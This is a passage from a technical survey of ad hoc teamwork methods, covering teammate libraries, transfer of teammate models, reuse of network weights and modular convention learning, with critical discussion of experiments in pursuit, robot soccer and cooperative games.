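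In both tasks, the BRDiv libraries gave significantly higher scores overall. The corner task shows why. The BRDiv library had one teammate for each corner, while one library from a rival method had several that headed for the same corner and none that headed for the upper left or lower right. Across the libraries, the correlation between the BRDiv measure and the score alongside hand-written teammates was 0.77 in the corner task and 0.80 in foraging, which corresponds to about 60% of the variation in scores.

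However, these tasks suited the method because it was clear how many teammates to generate. The researchers generated four for a task with four corners, and six for a foraging game in which three objects can be collected in six orders. In soccer, nobody knows how many responses a library would need. BRDiv also did worse than its rivals in a cooking task with hand-written teammates, many of which could do only part of the job, such as preparing ingredients but not serving the dish. Because BRDiv rewards teammates that score highly with their best responses, it produces few clumsy partners, and the agent gets little practice with them.

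A wrong choice also does more harm when the policies in the library are incompatible. In the corner task, the policy for the wrong corner earns no reward. An agent can allow for this by weighing how much it would lose from each possible mistake as well as how likely the mistake is. Albrecht and colleagues do something similar when they set the agent's initial beliefs. For every pair of types, they calculate what the agent would lose by planning for one type when its partner was the other, then find the starting probabilities that minimize the worst expected loss. The calculation covers only the known types, so it doesn't protect against a partner that none of them describes.

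### What resemblance guarantees

At the fork, the new teammate differed completely from A at one decisive moment. A teammate that is very close to a past one in every situation might be safe, and we can calculate how close it has to be.

Let B be a past teammate and C the new one. Both are memoryless, meaning their choices depend only on the current state. In every state, their action probabilities differ by at most δ in *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. For example, if B goes left 60% of the time and C 59%, and both otherwise go right, the total variation is 0.01. All rewards lie between 0 and R.

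Begin with a single policy π, and imagine it playing two copies of the game from the same starting state, one with B and one with C. We can match the random choices in the two games so that, whenever the states are the same, the two teammates act alike with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The games stay identical until the teammates first act differently. If steps are numbered from 0, the chance that this has happened by step t is at most (t + 1)δ, and it changes the reward at that step by at most R. Adding up the discounted differences gives

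|V(π, B) − V(π, C)| ≤ δR · Σ (t + 1)γᵗ = δR / (1 − γ)²

The square appears because a longer game offers more chances for the teammates to diverge, and each divergence can affect everything that follows.

Now compare π_B, the best response to B, with π_C, the best response to C. If π_C plays with B instead of C, its score falls by at most δR/(1 − γ)². With B, π_B does at least as well as π_C, by definition. If π_B then plays with C instead of B, its score falls by at most the same amount again. Therefore

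V*(C) − V(π_B, C) ≤ 2δR / (1 − γ)²

With R at 1 and γ at 0.95, the highest possible score is 20. If the teammates differ by no more than 0.01 in any state, the agent may still lose up to 8 points. If they differ by 0.025, the bound on the loss reaches 20 and so guarantees nothing. Replacing (t + 1)δ with the exact chance of divergence, 1 − (1 − δ)^(t+1), tightens the bound somewhat. The possible loss at 0.01 drops to 6.7 points, and the bound doesn't reach 20 until the difference is about 0.048, which is still less than five percentage points in how often the teammate makes a given move.

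The condition is also hard to meet in a team and hard to check. If three teammates choose independently and each differs from its counterpart by 0.01, the team as a whole may differ by almost 0.03. The agent would need to see the same state roughly 400 to 800 times to distinguish, by two standard errors, a move that a teammate makes 1% of the time from one it makes 2% of the time. It can't use an average over states instead, because δ is set by the worst state. The teammate at the fork matched A in 19 states out of 20, but in the remaining state the two always did opposite things.

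All this concerns the worst case. Most small differences in behaviour do little harm, because most moves are not decisive and many mistakes can be corrected. But resemblance alone doesn't guarantee a good score, so whether a similar policy is good enough depends on the task.

### How wrong the types may be

Sometimes even very inaccurate types do no harm. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a partner that alternates between left and right, starting with left. The agent has to match its partner's action once. Its library contains a type that always goes right and a type that repeats the sequence left, right, right. Each type is correct only about half the time, but both correctly predict "right" on the second move, so the agent completes the task by then.

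Now suppose the library contains only a type that alternates in the opposite order, starting with right. The agent always expects the wrong action from its teammate, chooses the same action itself, and never finishes the task, although at every step it believes it is about to. Albrecht and colleagues call a library *critical* if it can lead the agent into a trap like this, where the task can still be completed and the agent believes its actions may complete it, but those actions only keep it in a cycle.

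The next question is how much of the performance of an ideal agent, which always knows its partners' types, carries over to an agent that assumes the wrong types. Both agents plan the same way and are rewarded only for finishing. The results are a series of increasingly strong guarantees.

| What carries over from the ideal agent | What is sufficient for this |
|---|---|
| Some chance of finishing | The library is not critical, and every action the agent chooses has some real chance of leading to the finish |
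| Certainty of finishing | The library is not critical, and the agent moves only to states that the ideal agent might also move to |
| The same chance of finishing, if future rewards are not discounted | The library is not critical, and the agent chooses only actions that the ideal agent might also choose |
| The same chance of finishing within any given number of steps | The two agents' games are bisimilar |

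Two games are *bisimilar* if one can sort their states into groups so that, from any group, both games move to each group with the same probabilities. Finished and unfinished states must be in different groups. For example, a teammate that approaches the casualty from the left could count as equivalent to one that approaches from the right if the rescue then proceeds at the same pace. The conditions in the table concern what the agent does and where that leads, and none requires it to predict its partner's moves correctly. A library can therefore meet them when its predictions are wrong half the time, or fail them when its predictions are right 19 times in 20.

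The conditions are difficult to use during play, because checking them requires knowing the partner's true type. Before play, a designer with a list of teammates the agent might meet could use existing software for verifying probabilistic systems to test whether a smaller library is good enough for all of them. The guarantees also apply only to tasks that the agent either finishes or fails to finish, not to tasks in which it can finish with a better or worse score.

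As a practical way out of the trap, Albrecht and colleagues suggest adding to the library a model that keeps learning from the current partner. If the model eventually learns the partner's behaviour, its predictions improve, the agent's belief shifts towards it, and the agent starts to choose the right actions. Any standard learning method would learn the partner's behaviour in the alternating game, but in a harder task it might need more time than the agent has.

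### Unseen teammates in pursuit and soccer

PLASTIC-Model did better than one might expect when Barrett and colleagues tested it in pursuit with the 29 student-written teams, none of which was in its library. At first the library contained only the four hand-written models. On the 20 by 20 grid, the team caught the prey 13.36 times in 500 steps, compared with 9.97 when the agent copied the student program it had replaced. That is 34% more, even though the agent planned with models that predicted these teammates only a little better than chance.

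Barrett and colleagues call the result surprising, since one would expect planning with a wrong model to do worse than playing the role the student had designed. The copying agent even had an unfair advantage, because it relied on the teammates' actual program. However, the planning agent did significantly worse than one that planned with the teammates' true behaviour.

They then replaced the hand-written models with models learned by watching the student teams, and varied which models were available to the agent to see where it lost points. The agent scored best when it planned with the current team's true program. It scored lower with a learned model of that team, because the model was imperfect. It scored lower still when it had models of all 29 teams and had to work out which one it was playing with, and lower again when the current team's model was missing and only the other 28 remained.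 Every difference was statistically significant, but the drops were small, and even with the model missing the agent did better than one that copied its teammates.

The last drop comes from meeting a new teammate. It doesn't correspond exactly to either coverage loss or selection loss, because PLASTIC-Model doesn't choose a finished policy.

The 29 teams might have been alike because students in the same class wrote them. Barrett and colleagues also tested the agent, using the 29 learned models, with 12 teams from the previous year's class, and it again did far better than an agent that copied its teammates. This is stronger evidence, though the two classes had the same teacher and much the same assignment. The 12 teams were also the best of 41, chosen for catching the prey in fewer than 15 steps on average on a small grid. This selection removed the most erratic partners, which may be the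 hardest to plan for.

The failure is probably mild in large part because of the task. Every competent predator heads for the prey, and any of the four squares beside it will do, so a sensible response to one team is often a sensible response to another. Many of the differences between the student teams may have been what Rahman and colleagues call superficial. In the corner task, by contrast, no policy in the library works when a teammate heads for an unfamiliar corner.

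Mistakes in pursuit are also easy to correct. PLASTIC-Model plans again from the actual positions before every move, so a wrong prediction about a teammate typically delays the agent by a step or two. If a teammate takes the square the agent was heading for, the agent can go to another. The robots at the fork could not correct a wrong choice this way. And because the planner samples from all the models it still considers possible, it tends to avoid moves that work only if one particular model is right. Still, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that there is no limit to how bad a plan based on imperfect models can be.

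Some of the improvement over copying may also come from planning rather than from the library. An agent that looks several moves ahead might outplay an average student program even with a crude model of its teammates. Barrett and colleagues did not include a planner that assumed its teammates moved at random, which would have shown how much the four models contributed.

*Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022) states that PLASTIC-Policy works only with a team that resembles one in its library. The study ran the soccer test that was missing from the original experiments. In the two-attacker game with five possible teammates, it removed the current teammate's policy from the library each time, leaving the agent with the other four. PLASTIC-Policy scored in 61% of episodes with helios, 55% with aut, 53% with gliders and 47% with receptivity. An agent that started from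 the same library but kept learning with the new teammate scored in 62%, 58%, 51% and 52% respectively, so continued learning gained at most five percentage points and lost two with gliders.

These figures do not show PLASTIC-Policy failing with new teammates, but they may understate its total loss. The learning agent may not have played the best response, and its average over 100,000 episodes includes the time it spent learning. The teammates may also have been too similar for a demanding test, because many teams in the league build on agent2d, which was itself one of the five. The largest gap was with receptivity, which came from the 2019 competition, while helios, aut and gliders were all from 2013. One team does not establish a pattern, but we would expect a larger loss with a newer teammate if the library worked mainly because the older teams had so much in common.

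## Reusing observations of past teammates to model a new one

When no model in the library fits the new teammate, the agent can try to build one that does. It has records of past teammates, and it may also get to observe its new team briefly before joining. In *Teamwork with Limited Knowledge of Teammates* (2013), Barrett, Stone and colleagues introduced *TwoStageTransfer*, an algorithm that learns a single teammate model from both sources. They tested it in pursuit, where an agent can use a teammate model to plan its own moves, as PLASTIC-Model does.

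The observations of the current teammate are the target data, and each past teammate's records are a separate source. Each example pairs a situation with the move that one predator made in it, so watching a team of four for 100 steps gives 400 examples, while 50,000 steps give 200,000. Four hundred examples are very few for a decision tree that must predict one of five moves from 16 features, and most situations that come up in play will not be among them.

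TwoStageTransfer can use the records of every past teammate at once, giving each teammate's records their own weight. Barrett and colleagues describe a common alternative, in which the agent uses only the records of the past teammate most like the current one. But a new predator might chase the prey like one past teammate and avoid collisions like another.

### Finding a weight for each source

The weight sets how much a source example counts in training. If the weight is 0.5, two source examples count as much as one target example. The agent chooses weights by *cross-validation*. It divides the target data into parts, sets one part aside, trains a tree on the other parts plus the weighted source examples, and counts the tree's mistakes on the part it set aside. It repeats this for each of the other parts. The agent tests the tree only on target data, so a source gets a high weight only if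 it helps to predict the current teammate.

In the first stage, the agent tries ten weights, from zero up to a cap, for each source on its own and keeps the weight that gives the fewest mistakes. It then sorts the sources from the highest weight to the lowest. In the second stage, it adds the sources in that order, trying the ten weights again for each one with the previously added sources included in the training data. Finally, it trains one decision tree on the target data and all the weighted sources.

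The second round of weighting matters because sources overlap. Suppose a rescue robot has records of three past partners, A, B and C. The new partner gives way in narrow passages, as A and B both did, and searches rubble in the same order as C. Judged separately, A and B each get a high weight and C gets a lower one. Once A's records are included, B's add almost nothing, so B may end up with a weight of zero. C's records still help because A searched in a different order.

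With 28 past teammates and ten possible weights for each, there are 10²⁸ combinations. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 300 trillion years. The two-stage search tests 28 × 10 = 280 weights in the first stage and at most 280 in the second, for a maximum of 560. Each test requires one tree for every part of the target data, so with ten parts the agent would train at most 5,600 trees. The two-stage search may miss the best combination. If two sources are useful only together, each gets a weight of zero in the first stage and probably again in the second, because the agent never tries them as a pair.

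The highest weight a source can get is

|T| / (|T| + |S|)

where |T| and |S| are the sizes of the target and source data. For 100 target steps and 50,000 source steps, this is 100 / 50,100, or about 0.002. The formula makes most sense as the weight of a single source example when each target example counts as 1. At the cap, all 50,000 source steps together then count for 99.8 target steps, so one source can almost match the target data but never outweigh it. Several sources together can. Five sources at the cap outweigh the target data by almost five to one, and 28 by almost 28 to one.

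The published pseudocode contains two mistakes. It selects the weight with the largest error, when it should clearly select the one with the smallest error. It also numbers the ten weights from 1 to 10, which makes the last one negative. Numbering them from 0 to 9 gives ten evenly spaced weights from the cap down to zero.

The cap can help in a case like the fork in the corridor, where the new teammate kept to the left wall like A but turned right like B. Suppose the agent has watched the new teammate make one trip of 20 steps, and has 50,000 steps of A, in which A turned left 2,500 times. At the cap, A's left turns have a combined weight of 0.9996, while the one right turn in the target data has a weight of 1. A tree that treats the fork as a separate case will therefore narrowly favour a right turn. An agent choosing between its old models of A and B would have expected a left turn. But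 if the agent had also met four more teammates like A, and gave all five the maximum weight, their left turns would outweigh the single right turn by about five to one.

Cross-validation would do little to prevent this. It counts every move equally, so a source that is wrong only at the fork makes one mistake in 20 moves and still scores well. Since each source has a single weight, the agent also cannot rely on A in the corridor and on B at the fork.

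Four hundred examples also give only a rough measure of a tree's accuracy. If a tree predicts 60% of moves correctly, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, and larger if successive moves are alike. Testing all the weights on the same examples removes some of the noise from the comparison, but an agent that picks the best of ten weights for each of 28 sources will still pick some of them by luck.

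### Methods that pool the sources

Barrett and colleagues compared TwoStageTransfer with three earlier methods that combined the records of all past teammates into one source of 5.6 million examples.

TrAdaBoost, from 2007, uses *boosting*, which trains a series of classifiers (here, programs that predict which of the five moves comes next) and gives more weight to the examples that earlier classifiers got wrong. TrAdaBoost does this only for target examples. It reduces the weight of source examples that the classifier gets wrong, on the assumption that they don't apply to the target.

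TrAdaBoost tends to overfit, learning quirks of its training data that don't recur. Pardoe and Stone designed TwoStageTrAdaBoost in 2010 to correct this. It first uses cross-validation to find the best weight for the source data as a whole. TwoStageTransfer borrows this idea but finds a separate weight for each past teammate's data. It also predicts categories, such as moves, whereas Pardoe and Stone focused mainly on predicting numbers.

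TrBagg, from 2009, draws many random samples from the combined source and target data and trains a classifier on each. It then uses cross-validation to keep the classifiers most helpful for the target.

Pooling discards the information about which teammate did what. If 27 past partners pushed ahead in narrow passages and one gave way, the pooled records mostly show pushing, and a single weight for the whole pool cannot give more weight to the one partner who resembles a cautious newcomer. TrAdaBoost can reduce the weight of misleading examples, but it has to identify them individually, using only 400 target examples.

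### The pursuit experiments

In each of the 2013 experiment's 1,000 trials, the agent joined one of the 29 student-written teams, chosen at random. It had 50,000 steps of records from each of the other 28 teams and had watched the current team for 100 steps. The score was again based on the number of captures in 500 steps. Every method faced the same random draws, so Barrett and colleagues could compare the methods trial by trial.

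TwoStageTransfer scored significantly higher than all three other methods. Adding its model to the library of 28 learned models also gave a significantly higher score than the library alone. Briefly observing the new team therefore helped even an agent that already had a good library.

How useful is harder to say, because the scores appear only as bars in a chart. The legend of the 2017 version seems to list the options from best to worst, as the legends of the other pursuit charts do:

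1. planning with the current team's true program
2. planning with a model learned from 50,000 steps of the current team
3. planning with the library and the TwoStageTransfer model
4. planning with the library alone
5. planning with the TwoStageTransfer model alone
6. planning with a TrAdaBoost model
7. planning with a TwoStageTrAdaBoost model
8. copying the teammates
9. planning with a model learned from 100 steps of the current team
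10. planning with a TrBagg model

Barrett and colleagues report that all the differences are significant. If the ranking is right, an agent that replaced its library with the transferred model would have done worse, even though transfer clearly improved on learning from 100 steps alone. The transferred model is valuable as an addition to the library.

The library probably does better because the agent can keep updating its belief about which model fits the teammate during play, while a single transferred tree is fixed after 100 steps of observation. An error in one tree also matters less when the agent plans with many.

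TrBagg did so badly that it appears to be a case of negative transfer, since the agent would have done better with only the 100 steps and no past records. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the cause is the simple model TrBagg falls back on, or the balance between source and target data, but changing the settings made little difference. There is far more source data than target data. If TrBagg samples evenly from the pool, only about one example in 14,000 comes from the current team, so a sample of 400 will usually contain none.

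The other three methods in the comparison all pooled the sources, so the results support keeping sources apart but don't establish that TwoStageTransfer is the best way to do so. Yao and Doretto had already published another method for multiple sources in 2010, a form of boosting that produces a candidate classifier from each source in every round. Barrett and colleagues mention this method and several newer ones, including an algorithm by Ge and colleagues that transfers from multiple sources as new data arrive. They suggest that such methods could be used for the learning step in PLASTIC.

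It is also unclear how much the agent gains by combining many sources. In *Learning Teammate Models for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2012), Barrett, Stone and colleagues tested an earlier version in which the agent watched the current team for 1,000 steps. They let TwoStageTransfer add only five sources, partly because training on all 28 could take more than 4 GB of memory. Transfer was significantly better than learning from the 1,000 steps alone. They also tested two versions in which the agent planned with both the transferred model and the model learned from those steps alone. One version transferred from five sources and the other from only the best source, and their results did not differ significantly. TwoStageTransfer's advantage over pooling may therefore come largely from finding one good source and leaving out the bad ones.

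### How long the agent needs to watch

Barrett and colleagues also varied how long the agent watched the current team, and they conclude that as few as ten steps are enough to produce a useful model. The agent did significantly better after 1,000 steps than after 100, but the differences between 10 and 100 steps, and between 1,000 and 10,000, were not significant.

Ten steps provide only 40 examples, so nearly all the detail must come from the sources. The cap allows this because it adjusts to the amount of target data. A source at full weight counts for almost as much as the target data, whether there are ten target steps or 100. The agent uses the few target examples mainly to choose sources.

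Such short observation looked less effective in the 2012 study, which measured how many steps the team needed to catch the prey once and used less predictable teammates. To imitate worn robots, each teammate was given a fixed chance, between 0 and 20%, of failing to move at any step, whereas the predators in the agent's records had all failed 10% of the time. The team failed to catch the prey within 10,000 steps in 13 of the 1,000 trials when the agent had watched for 10 steps, and in 12 when it had watched for 100.

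Barrett and colleagues left these trials out of the averages, though they note that the failures indicate poor performance. Counting each of the 13 trials as 10,000 steps would have raised the average by about 130 steps. For comparison, in the later tests with the four hand-written models, the team needed about 37 steps per capture.

Failures of this kind would barely affect the results of the later experiments. Performance there was the number of captures in 500 steps, so a trial in which the team got stuck scored zero, and 13 such trials in 1,000 would lower the average by little more than 1%. Ten steps of watching may therefore be enough for a good average but not for reliable performance. If one in 80 of a rescue robot's searches never ended, that could matter more than a small improvement in the others.

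Transfer seems to have made these failures more common. In the test with 1,000 target steps, Barrett and colleagues traced a small number of very long episodes to errors in the learned models. For example, an agent might wait beside the prey for a teammate to take the last free square because past teammates would have done so. These episodes were less frequent when the agent planned with the model learned from the target data alone, but that model did worse on average, so they had the agent plan with both that model and the transferred one.

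Watching the team before joining it is also limiting because the agent sees how its future teammates behave with the predator it will replace, but its own moves may lead the team into positions that never came up while it was watching.

### What a transferred model adds to the library

TwoStageTransfer mainly reduces the coverage loss. The agent plans with a model of the new teammate, so it can find a response that none of its old models would have led to.

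The selection loss may remain, because the agent still has to come to believe the new model. With equal starting probabilities, a transferred model that joins 28 others starts at 1/29, or about 3.4%. Suppose it gives the teammates' actual moves a probability of 0.7 on every step, while each of the others gives them 0.5. Under the polynomial weights rule with η at 0.1, the new model's weight grows by about 2.1% per step relative to each of the others. The agent's belief in it then takes 160 steps to reach one half, almost a third of the 500-step test. The agent could shorten this delay by giving the model a higher starting probability, based on how well it predicted the target examples set aside in cross-validation.

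In all the transfer experiments, the past and current teammates came from the same class of students. Transfer to a different group may be harder. When Barrett and colleagues tested the agent with the 12 teams from the other class, without any transfer, it did slightly but significantly worse using the 29 learned models than using the four hand-written ones. The researchers suggest that a larger and more varied set of past teammates might close the gap.

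New teammates may also differ in what they can do. *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams* (Nigam, 2026) considers rescue robots from different organisations, which may differ in their attitude to risk or in capabilities such as sensing and manipulation. Records of past partners could still help to model a robot that takes more risks, if some of those partners took risks too. But if the new robot can lift a beam that no past partner could move, no weighting of the old records will produce an example of that. This problem didn't arise in pursuit, where every predator had the same five moves.

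The method also depends on the agent being able to plan. In pursuit, the agent can plan, so predicting its teammates' moves more accurately directly improves its own. In robot soccer, planning was impractical and the agent relied on learned policies, so even if it could predict a new teammate's moves, it would still have to learn how to play with that teammate.

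## Reusing trained network weights, whole or in part

A soccer agent that plays from learned policies needs a new policy for a new teammate. PLASTIC-Policy used 100,000 games to learn each policy in its library, far more than a newcomer can expect to play before its results matter. If the policies are neural networks, the agent can save time by starting from one it has already trained. A neural network passes its inputs through a series of *layers*. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, and training adjusts the *weights* in those sums. The weights hold what the agent learned about playing with a past team, so a new network with the same weights plays the same way until further training changes it.

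OTLPP, a 2022 algorithm, adds this step to PLASTIC-Policy. It is the agent that kept learning in the soccer test described earlier, where the library never included the current teammate's policy.

### Copying the most similar team's network

Before play, OTLPP trains a deep Q-network with each past team. Each network has about 538,000 weights. It takes 12 features of the game as input, passes them through three layers of 512 units, and outputs an estimated value for each of 11 actions. Over 25 games with a new teammate, the agent updates its belief about which past team the teammate resembles, as PLASTIC-Policy does. It then copies all the weights from the most likely team's network into a new network and trains that network on its games with the current teammate.

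Like PLASTIC-Policy, the agent compares what happens next with the closest record of each past team, but it looks only at the teammate's position. For a difference Δ in either coordinate, it calculates

P = 1 − 2 · |F(Δ) − ½|

where F is the cumulative normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4. An exact match gives 1, a difference of 4 gives 0.32, and a difference of 8 gives 0.05. The agent multiplies the results for the two coordinates and uses the product in the polynomial weights rule. It leaves out the opponents' movements and its own, because they don't help to identify the teammate.

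OTLPP's limit is 25 games because by then the agent almost always identifies a known team correctly. With a new team, some past team will still rank first after 25 games, however poor the match. OTLPP copies the network for that past team and relies on further training to correct whatever doesn't fit. It never decides whether the team is new, which Deep BPR+, a method covered in the next section, tries to do.

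### Which layers to copy, and which to freeze

An agent can also copy only some of the layers. Early layers tend to represent general features, such as whether there is a clear path to the goal, while the last layers turn those features into values for particular actions. OTLPP copies every layer, on the expectation that good play with the new teammate will have much in common with good play with the old one, since the pitch, rules and aim of the game stay the same. The OTLPP paper suggests that copying only the early layers might work better if the change of team altered the problem more.

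The designer also has to decide whether to *freeze* the copied layers, which means leaving their weights unchanged during further training. Freezing prevents a few unusual games from overwriting old knowledge. It also leaves the agent much less to learn. If only the output layer is trained in a network of OTLPP's size, the agent adjusts about 5,600 of the 538,000 weights, or 1%. But a frozen layer can pass on only the distinctions it already makes. If every past teammate ran towards the goal, the frozen layers may not detect that the new one is dropping back, and the output layer then cannot respond to it. OTLPP continues to train the whole network.

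Copying the last layer carries over the agent's habits with the old team as well as its general skill. Suppose an agent meets the teammate at the fork in the corridor, which keeps to the left wall like past partner A but then turns right. The agent copies the network it trained with A, in which turning left at the fork has a value of 1 and turning right a value of 0. After each trip, it moves the value of the turn it took a tenth of the way towards the result, which is 1 for a rescue and 0 for a failure. One failed left turn lowers the value of turning left to 0.9, and a second lowers it to 0.81. The agent will keep turning left unless it sometimes tries the other branch at random. One successful right turn raises the value of turning right to 0.1, but the agent needs 22 failed left turns in total before it prefers turning right.

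After its first success on the right, a network whose values all started at zero would favor that side. It would also have to learn to walk down the corridor, which the copied network can already do. So the copied network is far ahead for the first 19 steps but behind at the step that decides the score.

### What further training added

In the soccer test, both defenders ran agent2d, and developers in different countries had written the five possible teammates.

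OTLPP started far ahead of an agent that learned from scratch, and its designers describe its play as close to optimal from the start. This advantage came from the library, because a newly copied network plays exactly like the original. An agent that kept using the old policy would have had the same head start. To see what further training added, we have to compare OTLPP with PLASTIC-Policy using the same four policies.

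Over 100,000 games, the difference ranged from a gain of 5 percentage points with receptivity to a loss of 2 with gliders. The mean gain across the four teammates with scores for both agents was 1.75 points. With the fifth, agent2d, OTLPP scored in 40% of games, its lowest rate, though this may be because agent2d was a weak partner.

A gain of this size may also depend on luck in training. The designers measured progress by saving the network at intervals and playing 200 games with each saved version, which gives each measurement a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Averaging many measurements removes most of this noise, but it doesn't remove differences between training runs, which the comparison with PLASTIC-Policy doesn't measure. If the designers trained the agent again, the loss with gliders and the one-point gain with helios might both disappear.

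Training time is a bigger problem for practical use. Games last up to 50 seconds, so identifying a team over 25 games takes at most 21 minutes, but further training over 100,000 games could take 58 days. A rescue robot with one afternoon on a site would get the head start from reused weights but very little of the gain from further training.

The agent might even lose some of the head start from its copied network, because it has to try random actions to learn. Its training schedule begins with 80% random actions and reduces them to 5% over 100,000 time steps, which is almost three hours of soccer. The test games with saved networks presumably omit these random actions. If the schedule restarts with each new teammate, the agent would play badly for much of those three hours, however good its copied network was.

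The experiment also does not show whether it matters which network the agent copies. The designers did not compare the most similar team's network with one from a random past team or the least similar team. If either had done as well, the 25 games of identification would have been unnecessary. They also did not try training a single network with all four past teams or copying only the early layers. They mention transferring from several teams at once as future work.

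The gain may have been small because further training is an ineffective way to adapt, or because there was little left to gain. The designers' description supports the second explanation. If the copied policy was close to optimal from the start, the library had almost no coverage loss, and the held-out teammate was not very new in ways that affect the score. A harder test would use teammates that need incompatible responses, as in the corner task. The copied network could then start with a score of zero, and the result would depend on how quickly further training could correct it.

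### Networks with a memory

Agents using PLASTIC-Policy and OTLPP had a good view of the pitch. *Ad hoc teamwork using approximate representations* (Sousa, 2022), a master's thesis from Lisbon, tested a library of networks with an agent that could see only part of the pitch. Its algorithm, POPP (Partially Observable PLASTIC-Policy), uses a recurrent Q-network for each library policy. Such a network updates an internal state at every step, so its choices can depend on earlier observations as well as the current one. For instance, if a defender blocks the agent's view of its teammate, the network can still take into account where the teammate was heading a moment ago.

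Sousa describes POPP as transfer learning, but it only chooses whole networks from a library, as PLASTIC-Policy does. It doesn't copy weights into a new network or learn anything further about the new team, so its results are evidence of how good a starting point such a library provides before further training.

POPP trained for 40,000 games with each of three teammates (agent2d, aut and helios). It then played 1,000 trials of 25 games each, with a teammate that was either one of those three or one of three new ones (axiom, cyrus and gliders). With a partial view, POPP scored in about 42% of games, clearly better than an otherwise similar agent without recurrent networks. Pairs of players from the original teams scored in 72% of games. When POPP could see everyone's position, its recurrent networks gave it no advantage, and its scoring rate peaked at about 54.2%, compared with 56.5% for the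 agent without them.

POPP scored about as often with the new teammates as with the known ones, perhaps slightly more often. Sousa concludes that the agent transferred what it had learned. A less favourable explanation is that it had learned little about any particular team. Watching the games, Sousa noticed that the agents usually passed to their teammate whenever they could, probably because the ready-made shooting action often failed when part of the view was missing. An agent that leaves the scoring to its teammate can do this with almost anyone, so it would lose little when the teammate changed.

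POPP's difficulty in identifying known teammates fits this explanation. After 25 games with helios, its belief was still spread almost evenly over the three past teams, with agent2d slightly ahead. According to Sousa, agent2d is unpredictable, so the agent's records of it cover an unusually wide range of situations. Whatever the current teammate does, agent2d probably once did something similar. Choosing the wrong network would have hurt the score more if the three networks had played very differently.

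OTLPP could make the same mistake, since it also judges resemblance by the single closest record. A past team with varied behaviour would tend to look like the best match for everyone, so OTLPP would copy its network too often. OTLPP also chooses which network to copy only once, whereas PLASTIC-Policy can switch to another policy if its belief changes later. Sousa suggests comparing several of the closest records, so that one chance match counts for less.

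### Separating the task from the partner

Copying a whole Q-network transfers knowledge of the old partner along with knowledge of the task, because the network doesn't store the two separately. But the physics of the task stays the same when the partner changes. In *TEAMSTER*, the agent learns one model of the environment and another of its teammates' behaviour, and plans with both. When the team changes, it keeps the environment model and revises only the teammate model. In tests in four domains, this approach was more flexible than PLASTIC-Model, which requires a designer to supply a perfect model of the environment. It was also more robust and efficient than PLASTIC-Policy, which implicitly relearns the environment each time it learns a policy for a new team.

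*On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can make a similar separation inside a policy network, without a model for planning. The paper distinguishes the rules of a task from the *conventions* that partners develop. A convention is an arbitrary choice among solutions that would work equally well, such as which hand signal means "pass". A basketball player who joins a new team has to learn its signals, but not how to dribble.

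Their network has one *task module*, which the agent uses with everyone, and a separate *partner module* for each partner. The task module takes the state s and produces two things: a probability for each action, g(a | s), and a set of numbers z that summarise the situation. The module for partner i takes z and produces its own probability for each action, hᵢ(a | z). The agent multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

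πᵢ(a | s) ∝ g(a | s) · hᵢ(a | z)

Training could divide the work between the modules in many ways. The partner modules might learn the entire task, for example, which would leave nothing useful in the task module to carry over. Shih and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each state:

D(s) = Σ | g(a | s) − average of πᵢ(a | s) |

The sum is over actions and the average is over the training partners. The penalty is zero when the task module's probabilities match the agent's average action probabilities across these partners. The task module then learns what partners have in common, and each partner module learns how one partner differs from the rest.

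Suppose the agent always walked forward in the corridor, while at the fork half of the past partners turned left and half turned right. The task module then gives "forward" a probability of, say, 0.98 in the corridor and gives each turn 0.5 at the fork. With a new partner, the agent adds a new partner module, which at first gives all actions roughly equal probabilities, so the product of the two modules is close to the task module's output. The agent walks down the corridor correctly on its first trip and tries both branches at the fork. Once the partner module gives "right" a probability of 0.9, so does the product. The agent has no strong preference for left to unlearn, whereas it did with the network copied from partner A.

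This works only if the past partners varied where the task leaves the choice open. If they all turned left, the task module would learn turning left as a rule of the task. Suppose it gives "right" a probability of 0.01. The partner module would then have to give "right" 0.99 just to make the two turns equally likely. Shih and colleagues train both modules when a new partner arrives, so the agent can eventually correct a false rule, but it starts at a disadvantage.

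They also prove that averaging over partners loses no useful information if the agent's best response to each partner is a single action in every state, and if what a partner does in one state reveals nothing about what it does in another. The average then gives the share of partners for which each action is best, which is all the agent can know about a new partner before playing with it. Without the first condition, the average is ambiguous. An even split at the fork could mean that half the partners need a left turn and half a right, or that the agent should toss a coin with every partner.

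The second condition is strong because it prevents the agent from using a partner's behavior in the corridor to predict its turn at the fork, even if partners who keep to the left wall nearly always turn left. An agent that reasons about types relies on this connection and, if it holds, can choose the correct turn on its first trip. The modular agent has to reach the fork and try a turn, but the teammate that walks like A and turns like B cannot mislead it.

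### Tests with simulated partners

Shih and colleagues tested the network on three cooperative tasks. The simplest was a matching game with four situations and eight buttons. Two players each press a button without consulting the other, and they score if both press the same good one. In some situations only one button is good, so the rules determine the choice, but in others two are equally good and the players need a convention. The researchers programmed some partners to always press the same one of the good buttons, and used others that had learned by playing with copies of themselves.

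In the second task, two players rebuild a pattern of one red and one blue block on a two-by-two grid. Only the first player, the agent, can see the pattern, but it can move only the red block, so it must use its opening move to signal where the blue block belongs. Each hand-written partner reads that move by a fixed code. For example, red at the top left might mean blue at the top right. There are 24 such codes for four squares. The agent trained with three partners and then played with six others. The third task is a small version of Hanabi with one colour and five ranks.

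The modular agent with the penalty generally adapted to new partners better than three other agents: one with a single network for all partners, one with separate modules but no penalty, and one trained by *meta-learning*, which searches for starting weights that can be adapted quickly. In the matching and block games, its task module also came close to the true average over partners, which suggests that the penalty worked as intended.

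All three rivals had also trained with the earlier partners, so the experiment shows that this form of transfer generally did better than the others, but not how much the agent gained over learning from scratch. The new partners also came from the same source as the old ones. A hand-written partner in the block game might use an unfamiliar code, but it still treated the opening move as a signal, always read it in the same way, and placed its block accordingly. The experiment didn't test partners that ignored signals or changed their code.

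### Rules and conventions between people

Shih and colleagues also examined whether people behave as the design assumes. They paired 46 people into 23 teams, and partners played the matching game online from separate rooms. The game had four buttons and three situations. Each pair had five tries, seeing each other's choices after each one, and then played a second game. Situation A had one good button in each game. Situation B had two, and a different two in the second game. Situation C also had two, which stayed the same. The table shows how many of the 23 pairs scored on their first try.

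| Situation | Good buttons | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One, changed between games | 22 | 21 |
| B | Two, changed between games | 9 | 11 |
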